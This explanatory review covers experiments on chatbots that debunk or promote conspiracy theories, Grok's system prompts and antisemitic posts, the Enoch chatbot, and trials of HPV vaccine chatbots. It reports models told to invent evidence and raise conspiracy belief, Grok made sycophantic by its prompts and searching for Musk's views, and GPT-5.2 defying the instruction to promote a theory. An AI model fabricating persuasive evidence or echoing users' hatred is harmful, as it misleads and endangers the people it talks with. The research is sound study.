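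In September 2026 the researchers added corrected data to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After correct screening, 748 people remained in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 had rated their belief both before and after the conversation. Belief still fell by about 20% on average, and the drop still lasted two months. The detailed figures, such as the 16.8 and 12.3 points, date from before the correction and may change slightly.

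The errors seem to have been careless but inconsequential. Costello told Retraction Watch that no finding or conclusion would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). More reassuringly, Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not on the team, told the same outlet that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

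### How a tailored rebuttal works

One participant in the 2024 experiments believed in the Illuminati, a secret society that supposedly controls world events. This person told the model that its reply was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense". The participant also called the reply helpful for deciding whether the Illuminati were real, but this doesn't mean the participant decided they weren't.

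*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) lists claims that models made in later debunking dialogues, and these show what such a response might contain. A man might think the moon landings were fake because the American flag appears to wave in the photographs, although the Moon has no wind. A leaflet about moon rocks would not address that reason. If he gives a model that reason, it can tell him that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out.

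He might reply that NASA could have covered up anything. One model answered a similar argument by pointing out that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over 50 years. He might then say that he doesn't trust the government. In a conversation on another subject, a model replied that general mistrust of billionaires or technology is not evidence. In another, it conceded that governments do sometimes produce misleading paperwork, for ordinary reasons such as hiding embarrassing mistakes.

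That concession lets the man stop believing that the moon landing was faked without having to decide that the government is honest. A debunking dialogue can therefore completely dispel a person's belief in a false claim without changing their distrust of institutions.

### Which parts of the dialogue matter

A conversation with a chatbot combines facts with courtesy, patience and length. To find out which of these changed people's minds, *Just the Facts* compared the original dialogue with seven variations, each with one feature changed. The 1,290 participants started with an average belief of 82 out of 100.

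| Version of the dialogue | Participants | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 333 | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| The AI informs instead of persuading | 127 | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are half as long | 137 | 13.8 |
| The rated sentence omits the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
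| Participants rate their belief before giving evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the last version, the one without facts, differed clearly from the original. The model still told people that their theory was false, but then relied on stories, analogies and feelings. In 91% of these conversations, the model used its first message to ask participants to consider the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. An earlier version of the paper, *Just the facts*, counted 1,297 participants and reported that the model had no effect without facts, but the newer analysis finds that it changed a few minds.

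The other versions could still differ from the original, because the experiment was too small to reliably detect differences below about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the original effect. For example, warning people that the AI is meant to change their minds might weaken a debunking dialogue by a fifth or a quarter, and the experiment could have missed it.

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, included a control group that discussed an unrelated topic with the chatbot. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, 11.8 points after a single tailored message with no chance to reply, and 1.4 points in the control group. The researchers estimated that one message kept about 79% of the dialogue's effect, so most of the effect comes from the first answer to the person's own reasons, which a clinic could put in a letter.

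In Rathje and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, facts also moved opinions more than validation did. But facts from a chatbot may not be the only way to weaken a belief. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that asked believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and they became less convinced. They may have thought of the counterarguments themselves.

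### Whether the messenger has to be an AI

If believers listen to a chatbot because it seems neutral, the same arguments should persuade them less when they think a human is making them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025). They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". All 955 were in fact talking to GPT-4o, which argued against a belief they had named. For some participants in each group, the researchers instructed the model to write more like a human.

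Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. "Expert" is an ambiguous word, and only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human in their final comments. Another 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Those who thought they had talked to a human changed their minds about as much as those who suspected an AI, though this comparison is weaker because people formed their suspicions during the conversation.

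Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs "not because of but despite" people's perception of them as AI. If so, neutrality is not a chatbot's main advantage. A nurse who had the right facts for each patient's particular worry might do just as well, but few nurses have those facts at hand or the time to discuss them.

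About half of the participants in Boissin and colleagues' study had no conspiracy theory to offer and instead named another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief in these other claims fell by only 5 points, compared with about 10 for conspiracy theories. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Still, Riley's mistaken belief that he had Richter's transformation involved no conspiracy, so the 10-point figure may be too optimistic for medical cases like his.

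### Beliefs tied to prejudice or party

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test for chatbots than theories about the moon landings, because they have sustained hostility to Jews for centuries and are often part of a person's religious or political identity. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one such theory. They assigned some to a debunking dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the others to one of two control conditions.

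The debunking dialogue substantially reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories compared with both controls. Participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and supported the study, describes the reduction in belief as lasting.

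The warmer view of Jews is the more surprising result, because the model argued about a claim and people's feelings about a group changed too. Rebutting a false claim about a hospital or health agency might similarly improve people's feelings about the institution. But an antisemitic theory is baseless, whereas a patient's accusation against a hospital may be partly true, and rebutting the false part would not address her other reasons for distrust.

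Party loyalty did not prevent people from changing their views either. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A tailored dialogue reduced their confidence in those claims more than simply telling them the claims were incorrect. Adapting the arguments to people's values worked no better than giving them relevant information. Confidence fell most among those who began with the most, perhaps partly because their scores had the most room to fall.

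### Needs and evidence

In the debunking experiments, thousands of believers read evidence against a conspiracy theory they had chosen themselves, and on average they came to believe it less. This contradicts a conclusion many researchers drew from theories like Douglas and colleagues', in which psychological needs attract people to conspiracy beliefs. These researchers reasoned that people who want to believe a theory will ignore or explain away any evidence against it.

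The experiments are much weaker evidence against the idea that needs draw people to conspiracy theories in the first place. A frightened person may take up a theory for comfort and later abandon it on good evidence. Albath and colleagues' survey of New Zealanders challenges that idea more directly. It found that changes in people's needs barely predicted changes in their belief in conspiracy theories.

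Psychological needs may also explain some of the belief that remained. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell by only 5.8 points among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world. This fits the needs explanation, but people might also know more about a theory that matters to them and have better replies ready. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points for people with very important theories and 14.7 for others, a difference that could have been due to chance.

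Costello and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that most believers have never seen good evidence against their theory. This agrees with Leung and Urminsky's search experiments, in which people's own search terms kept them from seeing the other side of an argument. But if the explanation were right, people who had already heard many arguments against their theory should have had less to learn from the model, and they changed their minds about as much as everyone else. Costello and colleagues suggest that the earlier arguments were too general to address the person's reasons for believing, but they have not tested this by comparing those arguments with the model's.

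### Objections to the experiments

All of these results depend on self-reported beliefs. Some participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted and lowered their ratings to oblige, which is known as a demand effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a study of two breaking news events, cites earlier work that found no meaningful demand effects in anonymous online experiments. It also argues that participants would hardly remember what the researchers wanted one or two months later.

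The version of the dialogue without facts is better evidence that participants were not just trying to please. The model still told them that their theory was false, so anyone eager to please would have known which way to move the slider, but belief fell by less than 4 points. If participants were only being polite, those who knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds might have reported a larger fall than the others, but they did not.

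A sincere change of belief may not change what people do. After the 2024 dialogues, participants said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, but few had wanted to join one beforehand. The researchers also tried to measure behaviour by inviting participants to sign a petition against their theory, but many of the petitions, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, were poor. For someone who believed the government was hiding aliens, it wrote a call for more openness about aliens. The researchers had to discard the results, so the experiments contain no usable measure of behaviour.

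The experiments used paid volunteers, but they did not simply attract people who were ready to reconsider. Participants signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. Costello and colleagues also tried the dialogue on 101 people from a less attentive survey panel, whose belief fell by 11 points, although this trial had no control group. The samples were better educated and less religious than the American public, but neither education nor religiosity reliably changed the effect. The researchers accept that they have not tested people who organise their lives around a conspiracy theory and attend its meetings.

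Distrust of AI weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a drop in belief about 2 points larger. Among people with fairly low trust, belief still fell by about 10.7 points. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) highlights the remark that the method "still works even for people who strongly distrust AI". This may hold only when people distrust AI in general. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that models persuade people less when those people see them as politically biased, and a believer could easily come to see a chatbot that defends the government as biased.

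Of the many characteristics measured in the 2024 experiments, including age, education and politics, only trust in AI and trust in institutions consistently predicted who changed their minds most. The dialogue lowered belief in every subgroup, but least among some of the people whose distrust made the theory attractive. The average effect in a general sample of believers therefore probably overstates how much a chatbot would persuade someone who already thinks health officials lie.

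The researchers' instructions to the model also matter. The version that only informed people worked as well as the one that tried to persuade them, but researchers had told even the informing version to present counterarguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that a model told to argue for a conspiracy theory can make people believe it more. Without special instructions, a model may neither weaken nor strengthen such beliefs. When Batista and Griffiths let GPT-5.1 choose its own examples in their number puzzle, it mostly confirmed people's guesses.

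People in these experiments did not choose to have their theory challenged. Costello and colleagues think it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would seek out such a chatbot. They suggest bringing the rebuttal to believers instead, for example by showing an AI-written summary of accurate information to anyone who searches for a conspiracy theory, or by letting AI-powered social media accounts reply to false posts. Both would reach people who had not asked for a debate, and the accounts might annoy them. But one tailored message had most of the effect of a full dialogue, so believers would not need to engage for long.

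Believers already use ordinary chatbots and write their own questions. An article that PsyPost republished from The Conversation warns that chatbots will probably reinforce false beliefs, just as search engines do when people use slanted search terms. The experiments avoided this problem by making participants state their theory and evidence to a model already instructed to disagree. Someone who asks for proof that the moon landings were fake gives the model a different task, and may never mention the evidence behind the belief, such as the apparently waving flag.

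## Chatbots instructed to promote conspiracy theories or to doubt authority

AI models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories as well as to reject them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports four experiments by Costello and colleagues with 3,996 American adults. They use the term "bunking dialogue" for a conversation in which researchers instruct the model to argue for a conspiracy theory. Outside the laboratory, Elon Musk's company xAI has instructed its chatbot Grok to be sceptical of mainstream authority, and the alternative-health publisher Brighteon has built a chatbot, Enoch, that attacks vaccines and climate science. No published experiment seems to have measured how either chatbot affects its users' distrust, so the bunking experiments are the best guide to what such chatbots could do.

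### Arguing for and against the same theories

The 2024 debunking experiments recruited people who believed a theory, but this time Costello and colleagues wanted people who were unsure. Participants described a conspiracy theory, gave their reasons for believing and doubting it, and rated a one-sentence summary on the same scale from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Because both groups contained the same kind of people, the two effects can be compared, which would not be true if one model had tried to convert sceptics and the other to deconvert believers.

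In three of the four experiments, the researchers told the model to argue like a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the other, they told it to use only accurate arguments. Participants typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes. The researchers included no neutral conversation for comparison because belief had barely changed in the control groups of earlier studies.

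Three of the experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Arguing for: change in belief | Arguing for: false claims | Arguing against: change in belief | Arguing against: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

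With the safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the small difference could have been due to chance. Belief averaged 55 at the start, so it ended near 69 or 43, depending on which side the model took.

The result for the standard model is more worrying, because OpenAI offered that model to everyone. It promoted the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the model without safeguards, and changed people's minds about as much. OpenAI had presumably designed its safeguards to address other dangers.

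One participant who talked to standard GPT-4o was unsure whether the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals that aircraft supposedly spray. GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, and the participant's belief rating rose from 49 to 99, a much larger change than most people's. By then the participant was writing that "we need to stand up to people in power", a step towards action that the belief scale doesn't measure.

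Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a person's theory. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7% when the model argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs almost entirely. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because the average participant started slightly above the middle and had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 65, for example, could fall by 40 points but could not rise by 40.

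### Why people liked the promoting model more

After the conversation, participants who had heard the case for the theory rated the model 6.15 out of 10 for telling them something new, compared with 5.14 among those who had heard the case against it. The first group also thought its arguments were stronger and its manner more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 points in the other group. The results were similar with standard GPT-4o.

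Some of this is easy to understand. Many people have heard the official account of the moon landings, so a defence of it contains few surprises. Participants had also chosen theories they found partly credible, and the debunking model had to tell them they were wrong. A company that trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would therefore have some incentive to reward the misleading conversations.

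However, participants rated the two models as about equally unbiased, whereas people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments on political opinions saw the chatbot that disagreed with them as highly biased. People who are unsure about a theory may be more willing to hear either side than people with a firm view of gun control, because they have less to defend.

### What the accuracy instruction did

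The researchers checked the models' truthfulness with Perplexity's Sonar, an automated fact-checker that searches the web and scores each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Perplexity also made the search tool that Joe Riley relied on, but in earlier research Sonar's verdicts had closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. In the table, claims scoring below 40 count as false. Standard GPT-4o's claims averaged 67.5 when it promoted a theory and 87.0 when it argued against one.

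The same fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the evidence usually supported the debunking model's position. But some participants chose the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still in dispute, and a model instructed to argue against that theory is not simply presenting established facts.

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments". When it argued for a conspiracy theory, its average accuracy rose to 85.6, and belief in the theory rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Debunking stayed about as effective as before. The researchers had not registered this experiment in advance, so they treat its results as exploratory.

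The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try. Often it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85.2%, it did argue for the theory but had only 64% of its usual effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these roughly reproduce the measured result:

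(0.852 × 7.6) − (0.148 × 14.4) ≈ 4.3

So even a truthful case for a conspiracy theory persuaded people somewhat. Costello and colleagues call using true statements to create a false impression "paltering". A chatbot could truthfully tell a worried parent that drug companies have paid large fines and that every vaccine has side effects, without mentioning how rare the serious ones are. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users were also misled by true but selective reports.

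False claims may not have been the main source of persuasion. In the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's promoting conversations, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average, so checking each statement would not have protected these participants very well. This result makes it harder to explain why the accuracy instruction made the model so much less persuasive when it did comply. The instruction may also have left GPT-4o more hesitant about its conclusions.

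### Newer models and GPT-5.2's refusals

In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models. They again allowed the models to invent evidence but left the developers' safeguards in place.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims when told to promote | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
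| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When Claude, Grok and Gemini argued against a theory, belief fell by 17.1 to 25.3 points. They changed belief more than GPT-4o had, whether arguing for or against a theory, perhaps because they wrote about twice as much. Claude raised belief at least as much as Grok or Gemini while making far fewer false claims, which is another sign that persuasion did not depend on making things up.

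GPT-5.2, by contrast, openly refused in 15.6% of conversations. In 62.5% it ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so the people it was supposed to convince came to believe the theory less. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, though the other three companies had not done so, at least for these versions.

But the instruction in this experiment was blatant, since it gave the model permission to lie. We don't know how GPT-5.2 would have responded to a milder instruction, such as one to be sceptical of official sources.

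### Private belief and public posts

Someone who becomes more convinced of a theory may not act on it. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues did not want to prompt people to post real conspiracy content, so in the fourth experiment they asked participants to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation and to say how likely they would be to share each one.

After debunking, the share of participants who would probably have posted in support of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would have posted against it rose by 22.2 points. Promotion had much less effect on posting. Claude and Grok raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share who would have posted in support rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 percentage points, and either rise could have been due to chance. Gemini produced no clear change.

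The researchers suggest that people are careful about what they share because posting something false can damage their reputation. This is reassuring for social media but less so for medicine, because a patient can stop taking her tablets or miss a vaccination without telling anyone. The experiments did not measure treatment refusal, which may follow private belief more closely than public posting does.

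### How well a correction worked

Everyone who had talked to a chatbot instructed to promote a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. GPT-4o then read the earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 finished at 10.

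This result may still fit the continued influence effect, in which a correction leaves some of the false claim's influence behind. People who had heard only the case against their theory ended about 12 or 13 points below their starting rating. Those who heard the case for it and then the correction ended between 6 and 10 points higher than that. The comparison is rough, since the correction addressed the model's false claims and not the whole theory.

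The conditions for the correction were also close to ideal. It came within minutes, from a model with access to exactly what the participant had read, and after the researchers had admitted the deception. By contrast, Riley had believed his Perplexity report for many months when two researchers disputed it, and they could reach him only through a son he had been arguing with. The experiment did not test whether a later correction would work as well, or whether the effects of promotion would last without any correction.

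### From uncertain volunteers to distrustful patients

These experiments did not target people with a settled distrust of institutions. The researchers excluded anyone who was nearly sure of their theory, and left for later work the question of whether chatbots entrench existing believers. Someone who already rates a theory at 90 on a belief scale has little room to rise, but could still become more certain or more ready to act. People who firmly reject the theory might not change their view at all.

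The researchers looked for traits that made people easier to persuade. People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Politics, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. A distrustful patient who trusts her chatbot unusually strongly could therefore be easier to persuade in either direction.

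Participants had also read in the consent form that the information might be inaccurate. People who use a misleading chatbot outside the laboratory get no such warning, so the effect on them could be larger. But they can also close the chat and ask someone else.

The experiments measured belief in conspiracy theories and trust in AI, but not trust in a hospital, health agency or government. Belief in theories that participants had not discussed rose after promotion and fell after debunking, so a more general suspicion may have changed. The chatbots promoted or debunked theories because they were instructed to, so the results show what a chatbot can do when a developer wants it to mislead people, but give little evidence of how often ordinary chatbots do so. A user could also ask a chatbot for the best case that her hospital is hiding something, but she would know that she had asked for only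 one side.

### xAI's instructions to Grok

Developers can steer a chatbot through its system prompt, which users normally don't see. xAI, unusually, publishes many of Grok's system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists prompts for several versions of Grok, including the one that replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. It also notes that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish none for their leading models.

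This openness followed two embarrassments. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to disregard any source that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, told them an employee had added it without asking anyone. In May, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. According to Neowin, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok also gave users an account of the change, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that a chatbot may make such an account up.

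xAI then published the prompts. TechYes quotes the one for replies on X, which told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and that "you do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Taken literally, this is sensible advice, since a good doctor does not defer blindly to authority either. The difficulty is that the prompt names only one kind of source to be wary of. It contains no matching warning about anonymous posts on X, which Grok also reads.

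The same month, Grok told a user that it was "skeptical" of the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. It attributed the figure of around 6 million to records "often cited by mainstream sources", as quoted in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. The figure rests on extensive documentary evidence. The reply uses almost the same vocabulary as the prompt, so a connection is plausible, but nobody outside xAI has shown that the prompt caused the reply.

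In early July, xAI gave Grok a new prompt. It told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". The new prompt went further than the May one, which had asked Grok to think before deferring, because it told Grok what to conclude in advance, though only about viewpoints and not about facts.

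### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised and blamed "deprecated code" in an update for making Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

xAI's more detailed explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, does not blame the line about the media. After testing the instructions separately, the company identified three that had caused the trouble. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown, including hatred.

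If that is right, the worst incident was caused more by sycophancy than by scepticism. Grok adopted its users' views and repeated them more forcefully, rather than examining the mainstream view and rejecting it. The same two instructions, to match the user's tone and to stay engaging, could also do harm when a user complains bitterly about a hospital, and a company might give them to a chatbot without any political purpose.

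But xAI has an interest in blaming old code rather than a recent, deliberate change, and outsiders cannot check its explanation. Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in any published version of xAI's prompts, and publishing prompts helps users only if they are the ones in use.

A week later, xAI also admitted that when someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said, so as to align itself with the company. It did this despite instructions not to defer to authority. xAI then added a line to the instructions saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" (Willison, 2025).

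### Whether the sceptical wording changed Grok's answers

The New York Times tested this more systematically by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the Times found that successive changes to the prompts had moved the answers towards conservative positions, sometimes soon after Musk had complained. This is better evidence than embarrassing screenshots because the reporters compared answers to the same questions under different instructions. However, the test did not measure whether reading Grok's answers made anyone more distrustful.

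Criticism from the alternative-health site Natural News suggests that the prompts had less effect on answers about vaccines. An unofficial transcription of the prompt, *Grok 4.1*, shows that the version released in November 2025 still had the instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. That same month, Natural News complained that Grok 4.1 and Google's Gemini 3 "parrot pharmaceutical industry talking points" about COVID-19 vaccines (*Brighteon AI outperforms Google and X in exposing COVID vaccine risks* (2025)). The site was promoting a rival product, so its account is not neutral, but it would have had little reason to attack Grok for defending vaccines if Grok had been attacking them. If a model is trained on a great deal of medical literature, its answers may still reflect that literature even with a sceptical prompt.

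xAI has also given Grok a much more direct instruction. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes prompts, visible on Grok's website, for characters that users could talk to. One was a conspiracy theorist, and its prompt told Grok to convince users that theories such as a secret global cabal controlling the world are true. This is a bunking dialogue in a commercial product. People who choose such a character presumably expect a performance, which should weaken the effect, but some may choose it because they already suspect that the cabal exists.

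The wording has kept changing. An unofficial transcription of a 2026 version, *Grok 4.2*, includes instructions to present different perspectives, push back when confident of the facts, express uncertainty when unsure, and not take its political opinions from Musk or xAI. These would be good instructions for a conversation with a distrustful patient. xAI has released several models since, most recently Grok 4.7 in September 2026, and their instructions may differ.

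Grok's attitude to authority now matters more directly to public health because the US Department of Health and Human Services promotes a nutrition website, realfood.gov, whose question box sends visitors to Grok. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* found that the chatbot would readily answer dangerous questions. A visitor who gets a bad answer there may reasonably blame the department as well as the chatbot.

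### Enoch, a chatbot built on distrust

Distrust was the publisher's reason for building Enoch, whereas Grok was a general-purpose product with an added instruction to be sceptical. In December 2023, Mike Adams, the founder of Natural News and Brighteon, announced a free chatbot about herbs, nutrition and natural medicine. In the announcement, quoted by Respectful Insolence (2023), a blog critical of alternative medicine, he promised that people could run it offline, where "Big Tech, Big Government and Big Pharma" would find it harder to manipulate or censor. Adams planned to release it by the end of March 2024.

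Enoch came out in July 2025, more than a year late, and Brighteon (2025) advertised it as "reality-based" and better than ChatGPT and Grok. In October, Brighteon (2025) announced a second version with "coaches" for wellness and finance. Another company, Above Phone, sells phones and laptops with the model installed. Brighteon says Enoch has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small enough to run on such devices offline.

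The publisher treats answers that promote conspiracy theories as successes. In one example that Brighteon posted, the chatbot calls climate change a "junk science hoax" whose ultimate goal is to reduce the human population, and says mainstream media suppress anyone who disagrees. The answer combines a rejection of climate science with an accusation that governments and journalists are plotting to kill people, so a reader who accepts it has reason to distrust almost every institution that might correct it. Natural News also praises the chatbot for revealing "toxic ingredients" in COVID-19 vaccines, among them graphene oxide, which the vaccines do not contain.

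These are advertisements, and Enoch may give milder answers to other questions. It is also unclear how much of its behaviour comes from training and how much from a system prompt. In an essay for Greece Fact Check, Kremidas-Courtney describes a chatbot linked to Adams that learned from more than 100,000 conspiracy articles and is gaining popularity on Rumble and Telegram. He argues that such chatbots are dangerous more because they affirm users' beliefs than because they hallucinate. That fits the experiments on agreement, but he gives no measurements of users' beliefs. There are also no reliable figures for how many people use Enoch.

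If training is responsible, instructing the model to be accurate, the remedy in Costello and colleagues' third experiment, might not work. GPT-4o could follow that instruction because it could tell true claims from false ones fairly well. A model that has learned false claims as facts could repeat them while following the same instruction. A bad version would also be hard for a developer to withdraw. xAI was able to change Grok's instructions for everyone at once, but a copy of Enoch on an offline phone stays the same until its owner replaces it.

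Most people who install Enoch probably heard about it from Adams and already distrusted health agencies. If a survey found extreme distrust among its users, that would mainly reflect who chooses to install it. Whether Enoch amplifies that distrust depends on what its users would otherwise have done. Those who would have read the same claims on Natural News may be little worse off, although a chatbot can tailor the claims to their worries. But users who would have asked Grok or Gemini no longer get the answers that Natural News complains about.

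## Vaccine conversations with hesitant people

Enoch attacks vaccines, but several research teams have tested chatbots that recommend them. Vaccination is a definite act with a date, so researchers in these trials can compare what people say after a conversation with what they then do, which was not possible in the conspiracy experiments.

In December 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Altay and colleagues randomly assigned 701 people in France to one of two groups. One could ask a chatbot that was not a language model about COVID-19 vaccines, while the other read only 93 words on how vaccines work. The Communication Initiative notes that the researchers did not mean to test whether a chatbot works better than a longer text. Health agencies need that comparison because they already have leaflets. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Sharath Chandra Guntuku of the University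 of Pennsylvania says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026).

### Chatbots and official leaflets

Guntuku's team ran the fairer test with the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted infection that can cause cervical and throat cancer. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), the team recruited 1,297 parents online in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children were old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 27.

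The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group received no message, and another spent at least three minutes on a leaflet-length text from their own country's health agency. The other two spent at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to persuade them and was given each parent's top-rated reason for not vaccinating. GPT-4o wrote in its usual style for one group and kept to three sentences at a time for the other. The table shows how many points higher intention to vaccinate was in each of these three groups than among parents who received no message.

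| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official text | +13.5 | +6.1 | +5.9 |
| GPT-4o, usual style | +12.1 | +3.3* | +3.7* |
| GPT-4o, short replies | +8.4 | +3.8 | +3.0* |

*Could have been due to chance.

GPT-4o in its usual style did about as well as the official text at first, and the version with short replies did worse. After 45 days, all three effects had shrunk by more than half, and neither chatbot had an advantage over the text at any point. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the text's effect was more durable, since it was the only one still statistically significant after 45 days. That conclusion is shaky, because GPT-4o in its usual style only just missed significance and the 2.2-point gap between it and the text could easily have been chance.

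The average rating peaked at 43 after the text and 40 after GPT-4o's usual replies, so the typical parent still leaned against vaccinating. Neither the text nor the conversations changed general vaccine hesitancy or intentions about flu and COVID-19 vaccines.

A larger American trial had a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* recruited 7,368 people in October 2025 who had unvaccinated children or no children yet, and who rated their intention to have a child vaccinated against HPV below 75 out of 100. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised intention by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters. A brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, raised it by 8.0 and 5.5 points, and the differences between the two could have been due to chance. An automated check of all 15,559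 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims found only 0.4% medically inaccurate, so bad information does not explain why it failed to clearly outperform the brochure.

An earlier American trial found that a GPT-4 chatbot did better than a CDC brochure. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure.

### Why tailoring may add so little

Chatbots did well against conspiracy theories partly because they could answer each person's reasons. Reasons for not vaccinating a child seem to vary less from parent to parent. Of the reasons Sehgal and colleagues listed, parents rated side effects as the most important (70 out of 100), followed by the view that vaccination is a family decision (68) and the child not yet being sexually active (65). A competent leaflet already covers side effects and explains that the vaccine works best before any exposure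 to the virus.

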